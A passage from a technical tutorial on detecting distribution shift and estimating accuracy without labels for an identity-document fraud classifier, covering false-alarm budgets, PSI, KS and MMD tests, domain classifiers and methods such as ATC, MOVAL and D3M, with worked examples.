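The log needs scores as well as decisions, because the scores of genuine cards can fall from 0.95 to 0.82 without causing any extra rejections at a threshold of 0.8. The outcome needs its own date so that the team can tell a month with little fraud from one whose fraud reports have not arrived. Storage is rarely an obstacle. An embedding of 2,048 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, so the example service would produce about 60 gigabytes a year.

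Data-protection law is a tighter limit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation keep identifiable personal data only as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. The regulation doesn't specify a number of days, so the team has to choose a period and justify it. The limit still applies after the customer's name is removed if the service can link the record to a person, and this can include records stored as embeddings. Separate anti-money-laundering rules require European banks to keep copies of identity documents for five years after a customer leaves, but don't automatically allow them to use those copies to monitor a classifier.

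Deleting photographs early causes two problems. If the service deletes them after 30 days and a bank confirms a fraud after 60, nobody can examine the forgery. The team also cannot compare a retrained network's embeddings with the old ones, so it needs the original reference images to recompute their embeddings. Alternatively, it can keep the old network running alongside the new one, only to produce embeddings for monitoring. The service can also keep confirmed forgeries longer than ordinary images, with a documented reason, and retain daily totals for each segment after deleting the photographs.

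### A fixed test set

A fixed test set helps the team tell whether a fall in live scores comes from the traffic or from the service's own software. It contains original photographs with known labels, stored as they left the camera. The team runs them through the whole process on every software change, and nobody may use them for training or for choosing the threshold.

The test uses the same images each time, so a change in its scores can't come from a different sample of images. If a new resizing library turns 40 of 1,800 genuine test images from passes into failures, the library caused it, and BPCER on the set has risen by 2.2 percentage points. If live rejections rise but the test scores don't change, the software that the test covers is not the cause. Incident A would show this pattern because the set contains only the old template.

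Stored photographs cannot reveal a change in a phone's image processing, such as a new sharpening routine. To detect such changes, the team needs physical specimen cards, a few common phones, and someone to photograph the cards again after each major phone update. Using specimens and volunteers' documents also makes it easier to keep the set for years. New templates should go into a separate section so that results on the original images remain comparable.

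### A budget for false alarms

An indicator is a quantity the team computes regularly to detect change. The example service might use five in each segment: rejection rate, average score, image sharpness, distance between new and reference embeddings, and the share of images sent to reviewers. With 40 segments, that makes 200 tests a day. When nothing has changed, a test at the 1% level raises a false alarm on 1% of days, so the service should expect an average of two false alarms a day. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

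The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 1% a day across 200 daily tests, each test needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01/200, or 0.005%. Alternatively, a team that has time to investigate one false alarm a week can set each test's rate to 1/(7 × 200), or about 0.07%.

Stricter limits miss more real shifts. Suppose the licence's BPCER rises from 2% to about 4%, adding 12 rejections a day, three times the normal daily variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, the limits compare as follows.

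| Level of each test | False alarms with no shift | Chance of detection each day | Average days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, uncorrected | 2 a day | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.07%, workload budget | 1 a week | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.005%, Bonferroni | 1 in 100 days | 19% | 5.4 |

All three limits would catch Incident A on the first full day because the shift is so large. The choice of limit matters for smaller shifts. Making false alarms rarer delays detection less with methods that add up evidence over several days. For these methods, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a lower bound on the average delay of roughly log(γ)/I, where γ is the average time to a false alarm and I is the evidence each observation supplies. For the shift in the table, I is 4.5 a day, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about half a day to this bound.

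Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Ba recommends for monitoring many quantities, sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/K) × α

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m, and raises an alarm for the first k. Suppose a new app version disturbs several segments, and the six smallest of 200 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0009, 0.0012 and 0.02. With α at 5%, the limits for the first five are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and 0.00125, so the procedure raises alarms for all five. Bonferroni at 5% would flag only the first. But when a shift affects only one test, that test usually still has to meet the Bonferroni limit, so the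 procedure helps little with a small change to one licence.

The false discovery rate is also hard to use when monitoring never stops. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that if nothing has shifted, every alarm is false, however long the team waited for it. They propose limiting the error relative to expected monitoring time. A team that accepts a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 100 days would set the limit at 0.1% a day. This method needs specially built statistics, so a simple workload budget is easier to start with.

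The team tests recent images in batches, called windows, and small segments need longer windows. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran a common drift index at its customary limit of 0.2 on census data with no shift. With 50 records a day, it raised false alarms on all 30 days, but with 200 it did so on fewer than two. The team can wait until a small segment has enough images, but any alarm will then come later. Overlapping windows reuse the same images, and *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) shows that repeated tests on them still raise false alarms far more often than the nominal level.

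The team also has to set a numerical tolerance before launch. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues leave that number to clinical judgement. The example service might investigate any alarm but call a shift harmful only when a segment's BPCER exceeds 4%.

### Who responds

Each alarm should go to one named person, with a deputy, and should include the segment, the indicator and a sample of the images. The engineer on duty can rerun the fixed test set and check for software changes within an hour or two. A document specialist should look at the sample the same day, because a specialist who saw a few dozen rejected licences with the same unfamiliar design could explain Incident A almost at once. Signs of a new forgery should go to the fraud investigators. Someone with the authority to send a whole segment to human review must be reachable at all times, including weekends.

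The deadline for stopping an incident depends on the damage it does each day. Incident B lets in 15 extra forgeries a day, so if the service will tolerate no more than 30 from one incident, it must stop the incident within two days of the first attack, including the time the alarm takes to sound. If the alarm sounds on Friday evening and nobody responds until Monday morning, the service will miss that deadline.

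## Detecting a change in the incoming images

Fraud reports and complaints can take weeks to arrive, but the photographs, their metadata and the model's scores are available immediately. A team can therefore compare a window of recent images with the reference set before anyone knows which decisions were wrong. The comparisons that need the least computation use counts and averages already in the log, and those that need the most use whole embeddings.

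### Capture quality and metadata

Sharpness, brightness, glare and card width are quick to compute and don't depend on the classifier. If sharpness falls on one phone model the day after its maker releases an update, the team can detect the change and identify the update as a likely cause. But quality measures won't reveal a card redesign, because images of the new card can be as sharp and well lit as images of the old one.

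For metadata, the team only needs to count images per template, phone model, app version and country. The usual test for such counts is chi-squared, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all categories. Suppose the team expects 150 images from each of four phone families, based on a large reference set, and a window contains 190, 150, 140 and 120. The sum is (1,600 + 0 + 100 + 900) / 150, or 17.3. If the mix of phones had not changed, the sum would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the mix has probably changed.

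The team could detect Incident A from the counts if the template software failed to recognise the new licence. The unrecognised category would gain 200 images a day, and the licence's count would fall from 600 to 400, a drop of about eight times its normal daily variation. But if the software mistook the new design for the old one, no count would change and the team would have to rely on the scores. The calculations below assume this harder case.

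### Rejection rate and average score

On an ordinary day the example service rejects 586 images, 396 genuine and 190 attacks. The total varies by about 24 from day to day by chance. Incident A adds 56 rejections, but Incident B lowers the total because the model accepts successful forgeries instead of rejecting them. The model would normally reject 19 of 20 attacks but rejects only 4 of the 20 new forgeries, so the total falls by 15, which is within the normal variation.

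The rejection rate changes only when images' scores cross the threshold. The average score also reflects smaller changes, but increases and decreases can cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in credit scoring, where one customer attribute can raise the predicted risk while another lowers it. In a document check, a new phone might raise scores while a redesigned document lowers them.

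Another option is to track how uncertain the model is. DataEval does this with entropy, which for a two-class score s is

H = −s ln(s) − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

A score of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20 and a score of 0.73 has an entropy of 0.58, so a batch of unfamiliar cards with middling scores raises the average entropy. Changes that don't affect the scores, such as slightly warmer light, don't trigger an alarm. Confident mistakes don't either, because a forgery that scores 0.95 has the same entropy as a genuine card that scores 0.95.

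### The population stability index

The population stability index, or PSI, comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether new borrowers resemble those on whom they built a model. Its input is a set of bins, such as ten ranges of score or a list of phone models. With qⱼ for the share of reference images in bin j and pⱼ for the share of new ones, it is

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

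The output is 0 if the shares are identical and grows without limit as they diverge. Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

Neither rule works well for Incident A. In the licence's segment, the share of rejected images rises from 2.9% to 12.3%. With two bins, rejected and accepted, the PSI is about 0.13 + 0.01 = 0.14, which is a minor change under both rules. Yet the model rejects 11.4% of the honest customers in that segment, up from 2%. For all traffic, the PSI is about 0.0003.

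The fixed limits also ignore sample size. With k bins, n reference images and m new ones, the average PSI when nothing has changed is roughly

(k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, 6,000 reference images and only 50 new ones, that average is 0.18, so a limit of 0.1 would raise false alarms most of the time. With 20,000 reference images and 20,000 new ones, it is 0.0009, and the same limit would miss almost every change. Du Pisanie and colleagues choose the limit by simulation instead. They draw many artificial windows of the right size from the reference shares, compute the PSI of each, and set the limit at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

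The PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two samples being compared, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single bin with a very small share can dominate the total and trigger false alarms. Merging rare bins before launch is simpler than switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) but is less sensitive to real changes.

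### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, needs no bins. Its input is one number per image, such as the score, for the reference set and for the window. For any value t, let F_ref(t) be the share of reference images that score t or less, and F_new(t) the same share for new images. The output is the largest gap between the two curves, together with a p-value:

D = maximum over t of | F_new(t) − F_ref(t) |

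Two samples from the same distribution still differ by chance, but the gap shrinks towards zero as they grow, as *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) explains. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds the critical distance

1.358 × √( (n + m) / (n × m) )

If the example service compares a day's 20,000 images with a reference set of 20,000, the critical distance is 1.358 × 0.01, or about 0.0136. Incident A cannot move the distribution that far. When a share δ of the images changes and the rest stay the same, no point on the curve can move by more than δ, and δ is 0.01 here because the new licence makes up 200 of the 20,000 images.

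| Comparison | New images | Reference images | Critical distance | Largest possible movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident A, all traffic | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.0136 | 0.010 |
| Incident A, licence segment | 600 | 6,000 | 0.058 | 0.33 |
| Incident B, licence segment | 600 | 6,000 | 0.058 | 0.033 |

Within the segment, the test should detect Incident A on the first full day, because the 56 extra rejections alone move the curve by 0.093 at the threshold. A service that runs 200 tests a day needs a stricter significance level than 5%, but this shift exceeds the critical distance of 0.085 even at the 0.07% level set by the workload budget.

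The test is likely to miss Incident B. A four-day window of 2,400 images would lower the critical distance to 0.033, but the curve would move that far only if the forgeries' scores lay entirely outside the range of the other images' scores. The model accepts 16 of the 20 forgeries, and the curve moves by only about 0.006 at the threshold. By the end of the fourth day, the service would also have accepted 60 extra forgeries, twice its limit.

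With very large samples the KS test fails in the opposite direction, because it flags changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% men, with 100,000 people in each sample. Treating the first sample as exact, they get a p-value of 0.15%, which is a clear alarm about nothing. They propose adding an effect size, which does not depend on the number of images. For two bins it is

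| p − q | / √( q(1 − q) )

The change in the share of men has an effect size of 0.01, far below the suggested limit of 0.1. The rise in rejections in the licence's segment has an effect size of about 0.55. A team could require both a small p-value and a large enough effect before sending an alarm.

The KS test is also less sensitive in the tails of a distribution than in the middle. For rare and extreme events, DataEval recommends the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails, but warns that this test can react to noise in the tails that doesn't affect the model.

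### Tests on embeddings

Two images can get the same score for different reasons, and their embeddings may still differ. The simplest way to use the embedding is to run a KS test on each of its 2,048 numbers. A Bonferroni correction for 2,048 tests raises the critical distance in the licence's segment from 0.058 to about 0.10, which a redesign could still exceed. But separate tests cannot detect a change in how the numbers vary together.

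Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole embeddings. It starts from a similarity measure called a kernel, usually

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / σ )

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = (average k between pairs of old images) + (average k between pairs of new images) − 2 × (average k between an old and a new image)

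Suppose each embedding were a single number, with old images at 0 and 1, new ones at 2 and 3, and σ = 2. The two old images have a similarity of 0.61, and so do the two new ones. The four pairs of one old and one new image average 0.22, so MMD² is 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.44 = 0.78. If old and new images came from the same distribution, MMD² would be near zero.

To compute a p-value for the discrepancy between the two sets, the program pools all the images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the discrepancy. It repeats this perhaps 999 times. The p-value is the share of results, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. An alarm indicates that the two sets differ, but not which images caused the difference.

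MMD takes a lot of computation on large sets, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. Comparing 20,000 images with another 20,000 means calculating about 800 million similarities. The result also depends on σ, because a very small value makes every image look unique and a very large one makes them all look alike. Many programs set σ to the median distance between the images.

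MMD typically misses changes that affect few images. If a share δ of the images in the window changes, MMD² is δ² times what it would be if every image had changed. Incident A affects a third of the licence's segment, so MMD² is a ninth of its full value. Incident B affects a thirtieth, so MMD² is 1/900 of its full value, which chance variation would easily hide.

A domain classifier is a second model that tells recent images from reference images. Its input can be raw images or embeddings. The team labels reference images 0 and recent images 1, trains the classifier on half of each group, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier does no better than chance.

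The output is the accuracy or the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of the classifier that distinguishes new images from old ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new image scores higher than a randomly chosen old one. An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

Suppose we take 600 new images of the licence and 600 old ones, and set aside half of each for testing. A classifier that can't tell new from old would score between 46% and 54% on those 600 test images about 95% of the time. In Incident A, a classifier that recognised the new template perfectly and called everything else old would be right on a third of the new images and all of the old ones, or 67% overall. In Incident B, even a classifier that recognised every forgery would score only 52%, which is within the range expected by chance.

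A domain classifier can also rank the images by how confidently it classifies them as new, so in Incident A the redesigned licences would come first. But the method needs more images than the other tests, and it will use any difference between the old and new images. If an app update changes the file compression, the AUROC may approach 1 even though no document has changed.

### The standard comparison of tests

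Most later work on these tests cites *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019). It tried the tests on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, altered with noise, rotation, adversarial changes or the removal of part of a class. It ran each test at the 5% level on samples of 10 to 10,000 images. Averaged over all the alterations, the tests detected the following shares of the changes.

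| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method Rabanser and colleagues tested needed only the outputs that a deployed classifier already produces. They were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction for multiple testing.

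Detection was much worse when the alteration affected only some of the images. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but 54% of those that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that searching for individual outliers might work better in such cases. Incident B affects only one image in thirty, even within its own segment.

The ranking may not carry over to document checks, for two reasons. First, the classifiers in the experiment had ten classes, so their outputs held much more information than the single score of a document check. Second, Rabanser and colleagues say that their approach is no defence against worst-case adversarial attacks. If a forger adjusts a document until it scores like a genuine one, it will also pass any test on the scores.

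Later work has shifted from artificial alterations to natural changes, and from detecting differences in the images to testing whether the model does worse on them.

### Scores for single images

Window tests give one result for a whole batch of images. A single-image score measures how unusual one image is, so the service can send an unusual image to a reviewer before deciding on it.

The simplest such score is the maximum softmax probability, which Rabanser and colleagues trace to Hendrycks and Gimpel. Softmax is the formula that turns a network's final outputs z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

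pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A low value for the largest of these probabilities suggests an unfamiliar image. With two classes, the largest probability is the larger of s and 1 − s, so it adds no information to the score the service already has.

Mahalanobis distance uses the embedding instead. With μ for the average reference embedding and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, the distance of an embedding h is

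d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance is large when an image deviates from the average in a direction in which the reference images rarely deviate. Suppose an embedding has two numbers with a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. An image with both numbers two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. An image with one number two standard deviations above average and the other two below has a distance of 8.9, although each number on its own is no more unusual than in the first image.

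Σ is hard to estimate for a real embedding. If the embedding has 2,048 numbers, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from the licence's 6,000 reference images, so teams usually reduce the embedding to a few dozen numbers first. The formula also assumes that the reference images form one cloud around their average. The example service's 20 templates may form 20 clouds, and a strange card that falls between them could be close to the overall average. Teams can avoid this by computing a separate μ for each template and using the smallest distance.

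Another way to detect a change is to measure the average distance from a new image's embedding to its ten nearest reference embeddings, which is the default for DataEval's nearest-neighbour detector. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this method requires no covariance matrix, and adding a new template requires only adding its images to the index. But neither distance will reveal a forgery if the network never learned to represent the trait that distinguishes it from a genuine document.

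### Three tools on aerial images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three open-source tools on a natural shift. They trained classifiers to recognise scenes in one collection of aerial photographs, then tested them on a second, independently gathered collection, using only the types of scene that both contained. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network; from 98.4% to 88.2% for a larger convolutional network; and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer. This shift was harmful by most standards, so a good monitor should detect it.

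Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, test windows of images. Almansour and Tonguz gave them ResNet-18's embeddings in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and detection generally improved with window size. The Cramér-von Mises test, one of the methods in Alibi-Detect, adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest gap. It detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance rarely detected it with small windows.

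These windows held only shifted images, which made the task far easier than finding 20 forgeries among 600 licences. The reported detection rates also come only from shifted windows, so they don't measure how often each method would raise a false alarm.

The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, scores single images, and its results were much weaker. Its six methods separated the new collection from the old with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. Mahalanobis distance did best, and maximum softmax probability reached 0.72. When the threshold was set to detect 95% of the new images, the methods also wrongly flagged 83% to 88% of the old ones.

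Even a weak score can be useful in a small segment. Suppose a score separated Incident B's forgeries from genuine licences with an AUROC of 0.77, and both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width. A limit that flags 5% of the genuine licences would then catch about 6 of the 20 forgeries and send 29 genuine licences to review. Applied to all traffic, the same limit would send about 1,000 genuine images to review each day.

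All six methods were fast enough to be practical on the graphics processor used in the study, taking less than 4 milliseconds per image after the network had run. Maximum softmax probability took about a quarter of a millisecond.

### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

The arrival of COVID-19 X-rays in March 2020 gave hospitals a natural test of monitoring. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. They tracked a convolutional classifier's average AUROC across 14 findings and separately ran an MMD test that needed no labels. For each X-ray, the test combined the classifier's 14 outputs with 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. It compared 500 images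 from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two periods.

The AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave, so the accuracy tracking showed no change. The input test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Some of the delay came from the method itself, which drew its images from 30-day periods and took longer when too few patients came in. The reference also moved forward in time, so the test counted a return to normal as another change.

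COVID-19 may still have harmed the classifier. It was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not directly show how the classifier handled it. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues point out that a shift can distort such labels too. The mix of patients changed at the same time, because fewer people came to hospital for other reasons.

In further experiments with artificial shifts, the test's sensitivity varied with the patient group and the number of images. With 4,000 images on each side of the comparison, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they warn that a monitor of this kind may protect some groups of patients better than others. When they raised the proportion of men, the test detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images,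 which a small hospital might take months to collect. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1.

### Why a detected shift need not be harmful

A test on images or embeddings responds to any difference, but the classifier's decision depends on only part of what the embedding contains. Suppose the last layer computes z = w·h + b, where h is the embedding and w is (2, −1), and a new camera adds (1, 2) to every embedding. The output changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so every score stays the same although every embedding has changed. In a document check with a single output, only one of the embedding's 2,048 directions affects the score.

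In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) shifted the embeddings of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. The classifiers' outputs therefore stayed the same except for rounding error. An MMD test on the embeddings still raised an alarm in all six trials, while the same test on the outputs raised none.

They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness. The embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. On unaltered images, each test raised a false alarm in only one or two of 30 windows, so general oversensitivity doesn't explain the difference. Typically, about 87% of the change in the embeddings lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs under study.

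The two classifiers were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had planned to require. Two other networks that exceeded 0.75 showed the same pattern. The alterations were also artificial. A change along directions that the last layer does not use may still become relevant later, since a retrained last layer could start to use them.

Even a shift that triggers a KS alarm on the scores may be harmless, because scores can change without any image crossing the threshold. How well a signal predicts harm also depends on how the team measures harm. In Badea and colleagues' experiments, the change in average predicted probability best predicted a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome), while MMD on the embeddings was a better predictor of a drop in AUROC.

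For a document check, missing a harmful change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. All these tests detect changes in the distribution of input images, P(X), so they can miss concept shift caused by forgeries that look genuine in the images.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether a detected shift is harmful that needs few labels. People label only the images that the domain classifier most confidently calls new, and the team compares those labels with the model's decisions. In one of their experiments, a model trained on objects photographed from one side received views from the other. The tests detected the shift clearly, but the model's accuracy didn't suffer. In Incident A, by contrast, a specialist who checked 50 top-ranked licences would find about 15 wrongly rejected. The team should not treat that figure as the error rate of the whole segment, because it describes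 only the most unusual images.

When the embeddings have changed but the scores have not, Badea and colleagues recommend checking the capture settings, image preparation, mix of devices and routing of images. They advise against withdrawing the model on that evidence alone.

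## Estimating accuracy when no labels have arrived

Comparing the classifier's decisions with true labels is the direct way to find out whether a detected shift is harmful. However, hospitals typically lack labels for the new images, as Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, and document checks also lack them in the first weeks of an incident. Several methods therefore estimate the error from unlabelled images, using either the model's confidence or the disagreement between models. Each method depends on an assumption about the shift that cannot be checked using unlabelled images alone.

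### Expected errors from calibrated confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the images with a score of 0.9 are genuine. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the last layer's output z by a constant T before converting it to a score. With T = 2, an output of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. Developers choose T on labelled validation images so that average confidence equals accuracy.

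The proportion of attacks also affects the estimate. Suppose half the validation images are attacks and, among them all, images of a certain appearance are equally likely to be genuine or forged. In the example service's traffic, genuine images outnumber attacks 99 to 1, so an image of that appearance has a 99% chance of being genuine. A team that ignores this difference in proportions will greatly overestimate the number of attacks.

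Let c(x) be the calibrated probability that image x is genuine. Every accepted image then has a probability 1 − c(x) of being a mistake, and every rejected image has a probability c(x) of being one. Adding these up gives

expected false acceptances = Σ (1 − c(x)) over accepted images

expected false rejections = Σ c(x) over rejected images

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives these sums, and the matching ones for correct decisions, as they work in the NannyML library. The error rates follow from the four sums:

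estimated APCER = expected false acceptances / (expected false acceptances + expected correct rejections)

estimated BPCER = expected false rejections / (expected false rejections + expected correct acceptances)

Suppose the model accepts three images with calibrated probabilities of being genuine of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and rejects two with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10. The expected number of false acceptances is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.14, and the expected number of false rejections is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. The expected numbers of correct acceptances and correct rejections are 2.86 and 1.30. The estimated APCER is therefore 0.14/1.44, or about 10%, and the estimated BPCER is 0.70/3.56, or about 20%.

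On an ordinary day the example service accepts 19,414 images, of which 10 are attacks, and rejects 586, of which 396 are genuine. If its probabilities that an image is genuine are well calibrated, they average 0.9995 for accepted images and 0.68 for rejected ones. The second average is above one half because attacks are so rare that most rejected images are genuine. The sums then come to 10 false acceptances and 396 false rejections, which match the true counts.

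*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025) extends the method by treating each of the four counts as a random variable, which gives a confidence interval as well as an estimate. If the images are independent, the variance of the number of false acceptances is the sum of c(x)(1 − c(x)) over accepted images. For the example service this is about 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 and the daily number should usually lie between 4 and 16. The interval covers only random variation, so it can be wrong if the calibration no longer fits the images.

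Calibration typically gets worse under covariate shift (Kivimäki, 2025, *Confidence-based monitoring*). *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adapts the calibration to the shifted data, but it was designed for tabular data, not images. One general way to adapt calibration is to give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones, but this would help little with a redesigned licence if no old image resembles it.

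In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that averaging the model's confidence estimated accuracy more closely than more complex methods in many cases, though the ranking depended heavily on the case. They used synthetic data, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

### Average thresholded confidence

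Another approach uses confidence only to rank images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which has two steps:

1. On labelled validation images, find the confidence level t for which the share of images below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On new images, take the share below t as the estimated error rate.

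For a document check, confidence can mean the probability that the decision is right, which is c(x) for an accepted image and 1 − c(x) for a rejected one. Suppose the model makes 40 mistakes on 2,000 validation images, an error rate of 2%, and exactly 40 of its decisions have confidence below 0.71. The team therefore sets t at 0.71. If 54 of the next 600 decisions have confidence below t, the estimated error rate is 9%.

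Some of the 40 images below t will be correct decisions, and an equal number of the 40 mistakes will lie above t, so the two cancel out. ATC estimates accuracy correctly on new images only if these two numbers are still equal. A new forgery that the model confidently accepts adds a mistake above t without adding a correct decision below it.

ATC also estimates the overall error rate, which is a poor measure of fraud when attacks are rare. The example service normally makes 406 mistakes in 20,000 decisions, or 2.03%. If it accepted all 200 attacks, the overall error rate would be only 3%. The team could set a separate t for accepted images, but on an ordinary day only 10 of the 19,414 accepted images are mistakes, so t would depend on about ten images.

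An earlier method, the difference of confidences, starts from the validation accuracy and subtracts any fall in average confidence. If validation accuracy is 98% and average confidence falls from 99% to 96%, the estimate is 95%. Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021) introduced it in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* and found that it predicted accuracy well across various shifts. They also found that distances between old and new images, including MMD, did not give reliable estimates of accuracy, so a team can't convert the size of an MMD alarm into an error rate.

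### Newer tests on images

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent large test of these methods, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on two collections of small everyday photographs, one with 10 classes and the other with 100, after removing training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. They then artificially corrupted the test photographs. They also trained a third classifier to recognise seven types of skin lesion in one collection and tested it on seven other collections from different institutions. The tests covered 197 shifts in total.

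ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for temperature scaling and 10.4 for the difference of confidences. Setting a separate threshold t for each predicted class reduced ATC's average error to 3.5 points. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, and a single correction cannot fix both.

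Li and colleagues' own tool, MOVAL, averages the probabilities from three methods, most of them calibrated separately for each class. The table compares MOVAL's average error, in percentage points, with that of the best existing method.

| Quantity estimated | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

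Sensitivity is the share of a class's images that the model recognises, so for attacks it equals 1 − APCER. Incident B raises APCER by 7.5 points, about half of MOVAL's average error. On the ten-class photographs alone, MOVAL's sensitivity error was 9.5 points, still larger than that rise. A two-class document check might be easier than these tasks, but these results give no reason to rely on an estimated APCER. Li and colleagues also chose different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, so MOVAL's errors may be slightly larger in a new setting than those reported.

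MOVAL is designed for changes in how people capture images, such as a new scanner. It works best if the rules for labelling stay the same, the population stays similar and the classes keep roughly their old proportions. For more severe shifts, the MOVAL paper recommends checking the calibration on a small labelled sample.

### How D3M uses disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). D3M raises an alarm when plausible versions of the model disagree with its decisions unusually often, but it doesn't estimate an error rate.

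D3M needs a last layer that turns an embedding into a bell curve of possible outputs for each class, instead of the usual single fixed output. The model chooses the class with the highest average probability over those curves. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept an existing network frozen and trained only the new last layer, so a team might not have to retrain the whole network.

Before launch, the team takes held-out images from the original data and records how much disagreement is normal:

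1. Draw m images at random, with replacement. No labels are necessary.
2. For each image, draw a set of outputs from the bell curves, convert them to class probabilities, and draw a label at random according to those probabilities.
3. Calculate the share of the m images for which the drawn label differs from the model's decision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the same images 5,000 times and keep the highest share, called the maximum disagreement rate.
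5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times to obtain 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.

With ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the label drawn for image i in draw k, and ȳᵢ for the model's decision, the maximum disagreement rate is

φ = maximum over k of (1/m) × (number of images with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ)

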